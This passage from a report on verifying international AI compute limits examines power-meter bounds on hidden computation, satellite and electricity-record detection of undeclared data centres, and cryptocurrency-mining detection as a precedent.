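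Sampling can also miss false entries in the log. If 300 reruns reveal nothing, up to 1% of the logged work could still plausibly be false. In the example, this adds as many as 750 chips to the 2,000. The verifier can easily shrink this gap by taking more samples, but that does little to reduce the unexplained 2%, which depends on how accurately the verifier can estimate the chip time the work needed.

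That estimate is difficult because honest services often leave their chips idle. The trusted cluster may complete the same work in much less time, and the difference then looks like spare capacity for training. A 5% error in the inference row would be 2.7 million chip-hours, almost twice the unexplained remainder. If the verifier accepts the operator's own figure instead, the operator can exaggerate the time its work required. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's best possible efficiency and power use as an open research problem.

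### How far a power meter narrows the gap

Power readings can help with the estimate because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much they help on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. Even with the number format fixed, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. The same power reading could therefore come from declared work that uses more energy per operation, or from declared work that uses less with undeclared work added.

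They calculated the most hidden computation that would be consistent with the readings, as a share of the chip's maximum speed in the declared number format. Each row of the table adds a condition to the ones above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden computation |
|---|---:|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Energy use of the declared work, measured in a rerun | 34% |
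| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two tested neural-network blocks | 7.1% |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its background power was not that of a cold chip | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100% because the chip runs faster in a simpler number format than in the declared one. These figures are worst cases and may not be achievable in practice. In a direct test, however, Kimpson and colleagues performed extra computation equal to 41% of capacity while matching the energy use of a run doing only the declared work.

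Reruns bring the bound down to 34% only if the verifier also knows the clock speed at which the chip did the original work, because speed affects the energy per operation. No method of independently checking the clock speed is ready for use, and without that check the bound stays near 100%. Measuring the chip's background power directly would reduce the final figure to about 3%. The 2% remainder in the example is therefore lower than any bound Kimpson and colleagues derived from power readings, even under their most favourable conditions.

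If 5.9% applied to the whole example facility, it would equal the output of 5,900 chips running at full speed, or about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. This is only a rough guide, because the measurements came from individual A100s and Kimpson and colleagues do not give a calculation for a facility where many chips share power and cooling.

### Secrecy and cost

The records include users' conversations, and a rerun requires the model, which may be the operator's most valuable secret. Hashes protect both until the verifier selects a record. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes keeping even the selected records inside the monitored facility, where computers in a sealed room would examine them and release only an answer in an agreed format.

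Each side may suspect that the other has tampered with those computers. The draft's solution is to repeat the calculation on machines from different suppliers and compare the answers, with guards and inspections as further protection. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation is correct without revealing its contents, would make the shared room unnecessary, but they are far too slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

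Even if the room is secure, the operator has to keep users' text until the verifier can no longer ask for it, which may conflict with a promise to delete it.

The reruns take little computing time. If each of the 300 records covers one chip-hour, repeating them all takes at most about 300 chip-hours out of 72 million, and probably less because the cluster processes finished text faster than the original chips generated it. Storing text is also manageable. At 20 kilobytes a second for each of 1,000 racks, a month of inputs comes to about 50 terabytes. Training records are much larger, since a single saved copy of a model may take terabytes.

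Most of the cost would come from equipment, guards and engineering. The draft design's target is a total below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their network device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined attackers, and that operators could probably get around them until that work is done.

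### Work outside the logs

Network taps record what enters and leaves a data centre, but chips can compute for weeks without sending anything out. The taps are meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving by cable. Someone could still carry the results out on a storage device, so the facility also needs guards and searches. Until the results leave, the only sign of undeclared work is computing capacity that the declared work doesn't account for.

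Training could also be hidden on chips that are exempt from monitoring. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit found no simple way to distinguish these from training. He proposed leaving some chips unmonitored at first and encouraging owners to have more of them monitored over time. Until then, the verifier could draw conclusions only about the monitored chips. Chip-level classifiers could help the verifier choose which exempt chips to examine.

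An operator might also combine several small gaps, such as the unexplained share of a declared facility, a few exempt chips, and other chips outside any known facility. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a safety margin, for example by setting the limit for each kind of violation at half the overall limit. They also recommend sources that don't depend on measurements, such as staff interviews and whistleblower protections, since a large hidden project needs people who know about it.

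## Hidden data centres among ordinary buildings and industrial loads

A developer could escape compute accounting by putting its chips in an undeclared building. The verifier would then have to find one data centre among all the buildings in a country. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how much harder this becomes for smaller data centres, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100.

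Their study, for the Existential Risk Observatory, divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, ensuring new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to require less computing. Inspectors can check a monitored chip equally well in a small cluster or a large one, and new chips are fairly easy to track because only a few companies can make them. But a small data centre looks much more like an ordinary building than a large one does.

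### What a satellite can show at each size

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which cooling equipment must remove. Much of that equipment stands outdoors, so it is the most useful sign to look for in satellite images. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of the equipment with the time each site would need to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's notification threshold. The times are calculated for chips that each run at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

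| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | US commercial buildings with similar equipment | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---:|---:|---|---|---:|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling towers or long rows of chillers | Very few at this scale | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | 43% of those above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% | 290 days |
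| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | 43% | 8 years |

The equipment at a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to overlook. *Methodology*, by the research institute Epoch AI, explains how the institute maps AI data centres and gives the example of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI used the fans to estimate that the towers could remove about 210 megawatts of heat, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. A 100-megawatt site would need three or four such towers, and probably a substation and rows of backup generators.

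A site with 10,000 chips draws about as much power as a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to have arrays of cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The chips need a building of only about 2,000 square metres. The survey figures in the table show that cooling towers usually belong to much bigger buildings, so an array of them next to a small building stands out.

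A cooling tower on its own is weak evidence of a data centre, because if 3% of smaller buildings have one, that is still 30,000 out of every million. The size of the equipment is more informative, but each tower at the Omaha building can remove about 30 megawatts of heat, so a 10-megawatt site might need only one tower a third as large.

At 1,000, air-cooled chillers replace the towers. These are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, and each can provide a few hundred tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts). One megawatt is about 284 tons, so one or two chillers would be enough. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices use the same machines. Only 3% of US commercial buildings have central chillers, but those buildings contain 19% of commercial floor space.

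At 100, the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container. Its outdoor cooling units look like those of any other building with the same cooling needs, and 43% of US commercial buildings, which account for 58% of the floor space, have packaged units of this kind. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a cluster this small has no distinctive features for a satellite to detect.

### Why the number of candidates grows

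Computer chips produce much more heat per square metre than people and lights do. If 10,000 H100-equivalents draw ten megawatts in a building of 2,000 square metres, they produce 5,000 watts per square metre, while an office might need cooling for roughly 100. Their cooling plant could therefore serve about 100,000 square metres of offices, and few buildings are that large. A plant for 1,000 H100-equivalents would suit an office building or hotel of 10,000 square metres, and a plant for 100 would suit a building of 1,000 square metres, such as a shop or a doctors' surgery. The smaller the cluster, the more common the buildings that have a similar cooling plant.

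The number of data centres grows too. Koopmanschap and Barten use a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The number above one megawatt must lie between the two. The estimate for the larger sites is probably too low, because it omits many Chinese facilities and some that companies run for their own use. According to a June 2026 entry by Bordelon on Princeton University Library's website, the research firm 451 Research has a database covering over 13,000 data centres of several kinds. That total fits the older range for sites above 0.1 megawatts but doesn't show how many exceed 10 megawatts.

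Inspecting every candidate is impractical in a large building stock. In a stock of one million buildings, a team visiting five a day would need about 16 years to check the 30,000 with central chillers and about 235 years to check the 430,000 with packaged air conditioning.

Better images help only a little. Drones and aircraft can photograph details a few centimetres across and view a building from the side, but they capture only its exterior, and a state can refuse them access to its airspace. Thermal cameras can reveal whether equipment is running. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, released one at 3.5-metre resolution showing heat from the cooling systems and substations of a large bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas. An AI data centre with similar equipment could give off much the same heat.

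### A classifier for satellite images

The best evidence for a limit near 10 megawatts comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The notes describe one of the smallest as a small university cluster.

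Four misses are too few to establish how often the classifier would fail on small sites. If its detection rate for them were 53%, it would miss four out of four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). The results are therefore compatible with any detection rate from zero to about half. They also don't show where detection begins to fail, because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Detection might drop sharply at 4 megawatts, or it might decline gradually.

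The perfect score above 10 megawatts also depends on the size of the sample, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't give. If a classifier finds n sites out of n, the lowest true detection rate compatible with that result, at the same 5% level, is:

lowest plausible detection rate = 0.05^(1/n)

If a classifier detects every data centre in a test sample, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 74% for 10 sites, 90% for 30 and 97% for 100. A classifier with a perfect score on 10 sites could therefore still miss a quarter of all large data centres.

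Koopmanschap and Barten don't report a false-alarm rate either, and a search of a whole country depends heavily on it. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a million industrial buildings, it would produce 10,000 false alarms, more than seven times the upper estimate for the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. A verifier could examine the flagged buildings more closely and cross off the registered data centres, but it would need a much lower false-alarm rate before treating the remaining buildings as suspects.

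Another weakness is that the sample contained only data centres that someone had already identified, so the test measured how well the classifier recognises known facilities. A building whose owner wanted to avoid notice might look different.

### How Epoch AI finds large sites

To find data centres, Epoch AI relies more on documents than on automatic searches of images. It usually learns of a site from a company announcement, news report, database or social media post, and then looks for the building. For example, after the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched satellite images of the area and found a large tract of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data centre it had already identified in Indiana.

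To tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory, Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features:

- cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans, around the building or on its roof;
- backup generators, which usually stand in a row beside the building and may have visible exhaust stacks;
- an electrical substation, which in some countries, including China, is often inside a building of its own with cables coming out.

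Few ordinary buildings have all three at the scale of a large data centre.

Permits provide details that the images lack. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit that lists their number and capacity. Their total capacity is often close to the site's peak power use, although Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less true of the largest AI data centres. Older images help to date construction, from clearing the land to completing the roofs.

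Epoch AI then estimates the site's power from its cooling equipment. It begins with the number and size of the fans and calculates:

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Equipment specifications suggest that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they ranged from 77% to 118% of that figure, but it had partly adjusted the model to fit those cases. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. When Epoch AI first analysed a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

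A Chinese site shows that the method also works without local documents. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch AI used the cooling equipment at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to estimate its capacity at 286 megawatts. The substation and backup generators gave similar figures, 304 and 230 megawatts. But Huawei had announced the site, so Epoch AI knew where to look.

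### The same computing power on less electricity

Cooling equipment reveals how much electricity a site uses, but how much computing that electricity supports depends on the chips. The figures for Omaha in the table below come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, those for Horinger from Xataka, and the rest from Epoch AI's list of data centres. The last column scales each site down to 10,000 H100-equivalents.

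| Site | Power | H100-equivalents | Power for 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 8 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 9 MW |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 12 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | 286 MW | 81,000 | 35 MW |

The Horinger figure may be somewhat too high, because one of the site's four buildings was not yet operating. Even so, a hidden cluster of Huawei chips would need several times as much cooling as a cluster of the newest American chips with the same computing power, so a satellite would be more likely to detect it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents and chips as efficient as Abilene's would fall below the 10 megawatts at which Clymer's classifier made no errors.

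Newer chips will widen this gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that chips' computing performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the power needed for a fixed amount of computing falls to a tenth in about five years (1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5). A new cluster could then match today's 10-megawatt cluster using about one megawatt, and its cooling equipment would look like a hotel's.

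How much this matters also depends on the training threshold. At today's efficiency, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and one with 1,000 would take almost eight years. A satellite search that works down to 10 megawatts therefore covers most single sites that could exceed a limit of 10²⁶ within a few months. It would not be enough for a limit of 10²⁵, which a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach in about 290 days.

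### How much Epoch AI misses

Epoch AI estimated that on December 3, 2026, its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in use, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported on the same project in November 2025, when its coverage was 15%. The project now lists 96 data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing power.

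Data centres missing from Epoch AI's data are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI prioritises large sites and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Most of its sites are in the United States, though it is expanding elsewhere. It acknowledges that some data centres are too obscure to appear in the news or in existing databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to start failing only at 10 megawatts, so an institute working from public sources may overlook sites that a satellite could easily show if someone pointed it at the right place.

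Some large sites also lack the usual features. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space. Even when Epoch AI has measured a site well, it may not know who uses the chips, because companies often keep their rental agreements secret.

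The 46% is not a detection rate for covert facilities, because nearly all the sites in the database left a trail of announcements, permits or news reports, which a covert operator would try to avoid. Other studies of satellite images have the same limitation. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two data centres, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with construction milestones that their owners announced.

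Public information is also scarcest in the places where a verifier might most need it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and cautioned that some governments deliberately underreport their computing facilities, which leaves gaps in the data, especially for China.

### What electricity records add

An electricity company's records may reveal a data centre that satellite images don't. Most commercial buildings use much more power during the day than at night, whereas a data centre's use changes little. A monitor could therefore search the records for a high, steady load.

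At 10 megawatts, many other customers fit that description. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants run day and night. The largest of the 137 US cryptocurrency mines that the Energy Information Administration has identified draws up to 500 megawatts. Large hospitals and university campuses can also use 10 megawatts. At one megawatt, the candidates include hotels, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive pattern at 100 kilowatts, where the United States alone has millions of customers.

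AI data centres don't have perfectly steady loads. Epoch AI puts their average use at 60–80% of capacity, because chips are sometimes idle and equipment needs maintenance. A monitor that flagged only nearly constant loads would miss some data centres, but allowing for more variation would make it flag more factories.

The records are more useful for ruling sites out. A site drawing a constant one megawatt uses 8.8 gigawatt-hours a year, so it would need more than five years to supply the 49 gigawatt-hours used by the 10²⁶-operation run in the earlier example. A verifier concerned about runs of that size could ignore nearly all small customers. The calculation has to assume the most efficient chips an operator could own, so the power level below which sites can be ignored must fall as chips improve.

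The electricity company must also be willing to share its records, which is unlikely if the government is hiding the site. The records also cover only power from the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can generate its own electricity and that US policy may make this common for lawful data centres, in which case a missing grid connection would no longer look odd. However, a generating plant has other detectable signs, since it burns fuel, gives off heat and, in the United States, normally needs an air-quality permit.

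Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining electricity records with images, since a building that looks normal may use an abnormal amount of power. They describe the two sources as independent, and the instruments are, but some lawful buildings resemble data centres in both. A hospital has both a large cooling plant and a steady load, so finding the steady load after the cooling plant adds less evidence than it would if the two were unrelated. The combination works best when a building's appearance doesn't match its power use, as with a warehouse that receives a few lorries a day but uses as much electricity as a paper mill.

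### Why training makes power use swing

A large load with an unusual pattern of power use might reveal more than a steady one. *LLM Inference Serving* (2024), a survey of research on running language models, describes a 2023 Microsoft study of their power use in the cloud, named POLCA. According to the survey, POLCA found that training demands so much power that it can strain a data centre's electrical equipment. Inference power use is less predictable and leaves more room to manage power, so the study proposed fitting more work into inference clusters by limiting the speed or power of their chips when necessary.

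Chips that train one model together change their power use at the same time. When chips serve separate users, most of the fluctuations cancel out because the chips start and finish work at different times.

Suppose that a site has 10,000 chips, each of which spends half its time at 700 watts and half at 400. If they all change together, the site's power swings between 7 and 4 megawatts. If they change independently, it stays close to the average of 5.5 megawatts. Each chip's power has a standard deviation of 150 watts, and independent fluctuations grow only with the square root of the number of chips:

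standard deviation for the site = 150 W × √10,000 = 15 kW

The power draw of the independent chips therefore varies by about 0.3% of the site's average, while that of the coordinated chips swings by more than half of the average. Chips running real inference are partly coordinated, since more people use a chatbot during the day than at night, but those changes take hours rather than seconds. The simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* relied on the same fast rhythm to recognise training.

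Ordinary electricity records don't capture a power swing that repeats every second, because a billing meter typically stores one reading for every 15 minutes or hour and the swing disappears in the average. A verifier would need a much faster meter at the site or on the line that supplies it, so this method suits checking a suspected building rather than searching a country.

### Smoothing for the sake of the grid

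Grid operators dislike these swings because power stations have to match their output to demand, and large turbines can't follow a load that rises and falls by megawatts every second. At certain frequencies, the swings can also cause vibrations in a turbine's shaft or oscillations across the network. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, published a report on such risks from large new loads in 2025.

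Engineers have responded with ways to flatten the load. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) addressed the problem, and at least three papers from 2026 cite and extend it. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* covers power electronics that buffer the swings, *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* covers energy storage, and *EasyRider* covers rapid changes in power during training.

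A buffer takes in energy when the chips pause and returns it when they start computing again, so the power drawn from the grid stays nearly constant. Each swing lasts only about a second, so the buffer doesn't need to hold much energy, but at one cycle a second, a 90-day training run would put it through 7.8 million cycles. Wear may therefore be a problem for batteries, and *EasyRider* cites research on how lithium cells age under many small cycles.

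A buffer installed to satisfy the electricity company would also mask the data centre from a verifier, even if the operator had no intention of hiding it. A meter on the grid side of the buffer would show a steady load, much like a smelter's. The verifier couldn't treat a smooth load as suspicious, because every responsible operator would have one.

If grid rules require smoothing equipment anyway, an operator pays little or nothing extra to hide a training run. This weakens the prediction in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that hiding the rhythm would be expensive.

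A meter between the buffer and the chips would still detect the swings, so a verifier with access to a declared data centre could ask to place one there. A verifier outside an undeclared building cannot do this. Smoothing does not change total energy use or the heat that the building must remove. Energy use and heat indicate how much computing a site could do, but not whether the chips are training or serving users, or even whether they are AI chips.

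### If the operator is trying to hide

The detection limits described so far apply to data centres that nobody has disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they conclude that a determined operator might hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000. They don't give a probability and describe the uncertainty as large, partly because intelligence agencies may have methods that don't appear in open research. They suggest a rough upper limit of about a million chips for the largest hidden cluster, based on the number of AI chips that nobody has traced to an owner.

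They also stress that their 10,000 limit for undisguised sites rests on Clymer's analysis alone. It shows that sites of that size can be detected, but it doesn't rule out finding smaller ones with better images or more time.

How easily a data centre can be hidden depends on the type of site as well as its size. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares places where a developer might hide 100,000 H100-equivalents and judges ordinary industrial buildings easier to use than underground or underwater sites, because building and supplying them attracts less attention. Once running, though, such a building may be easier to detect because its heat and equipment are at the surface. This suggests that a verifier should look at underground and undersea projects mainly during construction but keep checking industrial districts afterwards.

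Other sensors, placed near a suspected building, can pick up sound, electromagnetic emissions, or vibration from compressors and fans, though damping can suppress some of these signs. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as useful for confirming a suspicion rather than for searching, because someone must first decide where to put them. Internet traffic is a weak clue because the heavy traffic between training chips stays on the site's internal network.

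An operator could also divide the chips among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, too little for power use to reveal a secret data centre. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, and each would be below Clymer's 10-megawatt threshold. If it ever becomes possible to train leading models over slow connections, a training run could use more chips than any one building holds.

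For these reasons, the same report argues that governments should track AI chips rather than data centres. Some proposed rules would be almost impossible to enforce by looking for buildings. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a proposed agreement under which owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. This threshold is about a six-hundredth of the size at which satellites seem to work well, and 16 H100s with their servers draw roughly 20 kilowatts, less than many restaurants.

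## Hidden cryptocurrency mining as a precedent

Utilities, police and security researchers have already looked for secret computing, because some people mine cryptocurrency in ordinary buildings or on other people's machines without permission. A Bitcoin miner combines recent transactions with a trial number and calculates the hash of the result. If the hash begins with enough zeros, the miner earns new bitcoin. If not, the miner tries another number. When the first k binary digits must be zero, each guess succeeds with a probability of 1/2ᵏ, so the miner needs 2ᵏ guesses on average. Mining therefore repeats one short calculation over and over, which makes it easier to recognise than AI training.

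### Why hidden miners steal electricity

Miners share about 450 new bitcoin a day in proportion to how fast they guess. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) gives a price of $70,995 per bitcoin on March 5, 2026, which makes a day's new bitcoin worth about $32 million. One machine the report lists makes 255 trillion guesses a second and draws 5.3 kilowatts. If the network makes 10²¹ guesses a second, a rate within the report's range for that month, the machine would earn about $8.15 a day.

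| Miner | Daily income | Daily electricity cost | Left over |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour | $8.15 | $6.36 | $1.78 |
| Pays 10 cents per kilowatt-hour | $8.15 | $12.73 | −$4.58 |
| Steals electricity | $8.15 | $0 | $8.15 |
| Steals electricity, runs at a quarter of full speed | $2.04 | $0 | $2.04 |

These figures leave out transaction fees, cooling and the price of the machine. They show why miners are tempted to steal electricity where paying for it would make mining unprofitable. Criminals who mine on other people's computers, a practice called cryptojacking, also avoid buying the hardware.

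### Recognising a miner from processor counters

In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) looked for mining in a processor's hardware performance counters, which count small events such as failed memory lookups. On each of two laptops, they mined 11 cryptocurrencies and ran 11 lawful tasks, including video encoding, 3D rendering, molecular simulation and a computer game. They made 50 recordings of each program, each 30 seconds long. Each recording tracked 28 kinds of event ten times a second, for a total of 8,400 readings.

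A random forest classified 100% of the test recordings correctly on one laptop and 99.9% on the other. Gangwal and colleagues don't report false alarms separately, but half the recordings showed lawful work, so 99.9% accuracy implies a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.2%. Five-second recordings worked almost as well. The classifier also recognised bitcoin-mining programs missing from its training data, because every such program has to perform the same core calculation.

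A profile learned on one processor model did not work on another, although it worked on a second machine with the same processor. Gangwal and colleagues think this limitation is manageable because manufacturers release only a limited number of processor models.

The near-perfect scores also come from favourable conditions. Each program ran on a freshly restarted laptop, and the training and test recordings came from the same 11 lawful tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the detector would mistake an unfamiliar lawful program for a miner.

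Processor counters also don't reliably detect mining on a GPU. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) describes an experiment by Pott and colleagues in which these counters detected mining on the main processor with 96% accuracy but were not sufficient to detect it on a GPU. Pott's team then trained classifiers on the GPU's own readings, including temperature, power draw and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari later used similar readings to look for AI training.

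### Recognising a miner from its magnetic field

Malware that takes control of a computer can switch off or deceive monitoring software. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a magnetic sensor, costing about $3, attached to the outside of the computer's case. Like Gargiulo and Kulp's coil, the sensor picks up changes in the current that supplies the GPU. It has no connection to the computer that an intruder could use.

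A GPU works through the guesses in batches of threads, which are small tasks that run side by side. Each batch causes a pulse in the current, so the pulses arrive at a predictable rate:

pulses per second = guesses per second / threads per batch

An Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti has 28 processing blocks that can each hold about 800 mining threads, or 22,400 in total. Dividing its 33 million guesses a second by the number of threads gives a predicted rate of about 1,473 pulses a second. Across 14 GPU models, the predicted rate differed from the measured one by 4.5% on average. When Xiao and colleagues removed either the heavy arithmetic or the frequent memory reads from the mining program, the peak disappeared, which helps explain why other repetitive programs don't produce it.

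The detector was tested on about 19,000 one-second recordings of mining and 58,000 of lawful work. The lawful work consisted of 80 tasks, of which 13 trained neural networks and 36 kept the GPU more than 99% busy. The false-alarm rate was no higher than 0.69% on any GPU model. But as in the laptop experiment, recordings of the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data.

The detection rate depended on what else the GPU was doing and whether the detector knew the model:

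| Test | Detection rate |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary mining on a GPU model in the training data | 98.6% on average |
| Ordinary mining on a GPU model missing from the training data | 83.3% on average |
| Mining slowed by pauses, with up to about three-quarters of output lost | Above 81% |
| Two kinds of mining at once | 70.6% |
| Mining alongside very demanding graphics | Below 50% |

Disguising the program's file made almost no difference, because the GPU still had to do the same calculations. The 83.3% comes from a detector trained on one GPU model. It missed about half the mining on the worst of the other 13 models, where the magnetic background noise was stronger.

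### Whether slowing down stops paying

Gangwal and colleagues concede that a miner could evade detection by slowing down or by running other calculations alongside the mining to obscure the pattern. They assume that the attacker wants to earn as much as possible, and argue that either tactic would reduce the number of guesses and therefore the profit. Xiao and colleagues also call very slow mining unprofitable, and add that it does the victim less harm.

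The argument is strongest for a miner who pays for electricity and hardware. A cryptojacker pays for neither, so mining slowly earns less but doesn't lose money. The thief in the earlier example still makes $2.04 a day at a quarter of full speed, and could make up the difference by hijacking four times as many machines. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to break into more computers, which neither team studied.

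Later research has not solved the problem. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) notes that detectors based on performance counters need administrator rights, and that miners can still manipulate the readings by slowing down or doing other work. Some researchers therefore combine performance data with network traffic, since a miner normally has to exchange messages with a mining pool, a group that shares the work and rewards. But Xiao and colleagues point out that miners can encrypt these messages or send them through intermediaries. *Unveiling the Superiority of Unsupervised Learning on GPU Cryptojacking Detection*, by Cao, Xu and colleagues, also uses magnetic readings, but with methods that don't need labelled examples.

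A detector for GPU mining also now addresses a smaller part of the problem than when researchers began this work. Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using mining in September 2022, and some of its miners closed down while others switched to smaller currencies. Bitcoin miners moved from GPUs to purpose-built chips years ago.

### Illegal mines in Malaysia

The largest record of hidden cryptocurrency mines in buildings comes from Malaysia. Its energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that 13,827 premises had illegally used electricity to mine bitcoin between 2020 and August 2025, as Malay Mail's *Energy Ministry* (2025) reported. The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, lost 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion.

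By the ministry's figures, the average loss was about $80,000 per site. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy 800,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 90-kilowatt mine for a year. Koopmanschap and Barten found nothing distinctive for a satellite to detect at about that size, but the Malaysian authorities found thousands of such sites.

Theft probably explains much of the difference. According to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025), Tenaga Nasional has turned to smart meters and an internal database of suspects. Meters make it possible to look for missing electricity in a whole neighbourhood:

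unexplained power = power sent to the area − power recorded by customers' meters − expected losses in the cables

If a transformer supplies 600 kilowatts, the customers' meters record 480 and the cables should lose 30, then 90 kilowatts are unexplained. As in compute accounting, the utility can notice that someone is taking power without paying, and then narrow down the address, without having to recognise mining.

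The database lists the owners and tenants of suspected premises, according to Free Malaysia Today's *TNB lost RM4.57bil to illegal bitcoin mining since 2020* (2025). Such records could help investigators recognise someone who moves a mine to a new address. The German broadcaster DW reported that police also raided several suspected sites in 2025, in an operation with energy regulators and anti-corruption authorities.

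The total doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many mines the authorities missed. The published figures also omit searches that found nothing, so they don't give a false-alarm rate.

### The cannabis farm that was a bitcoin mine

In May 2021, West Midlands Police in England raided an industrial unit in Sandwell, expecting to find a cannabis farm. People had been visiting the unit at different times of day, wiring and ventilation ducts were visible, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat. Inside, officers found about 100 computers mining bitcoin on stolen electricity.

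A cryptocurrency mine is easy to mistake for a cannabis farm because computers and lamps both turn almost all their electricity into heat. The amount of heat a thermal camera detects from a building therefore doesn't show which of them is inside. A hundred Antminer S9s, an older type of mining machine that draws 1,372 watts, would produce 137 kilowatts of heat. About 230 cannabis lamps of 600 watts each, or a cluster of roughly 140 H100s with their servers and cooling, would produce the same amount. All three need strong ventilation, and anyone who steals the power for them has a reason to tamper with the wiring.

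Once inside, the police could see at a glance that the unit contained computers instead of plants. An inspector who entered a suspected AI site could confirm that it held undeclared AI hardware, but would still need records or measurements to determine what the chips had been doing.

### Counting mines across a country

Even lawful cryptocurrency mines can be hard to count. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) describes how the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) identified 137 of them. The agency searched trade publications, company financial reports, news articles and the internet, and used mining companies' replies to letters from members of Congress. It then looked for each facility's location and maximum power use.

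| Information found | Number of facilities |
|---|---:|
| Existence of the facility | 137 |
| Maximum power use | 101 |
| Both location and capacity | 52 |

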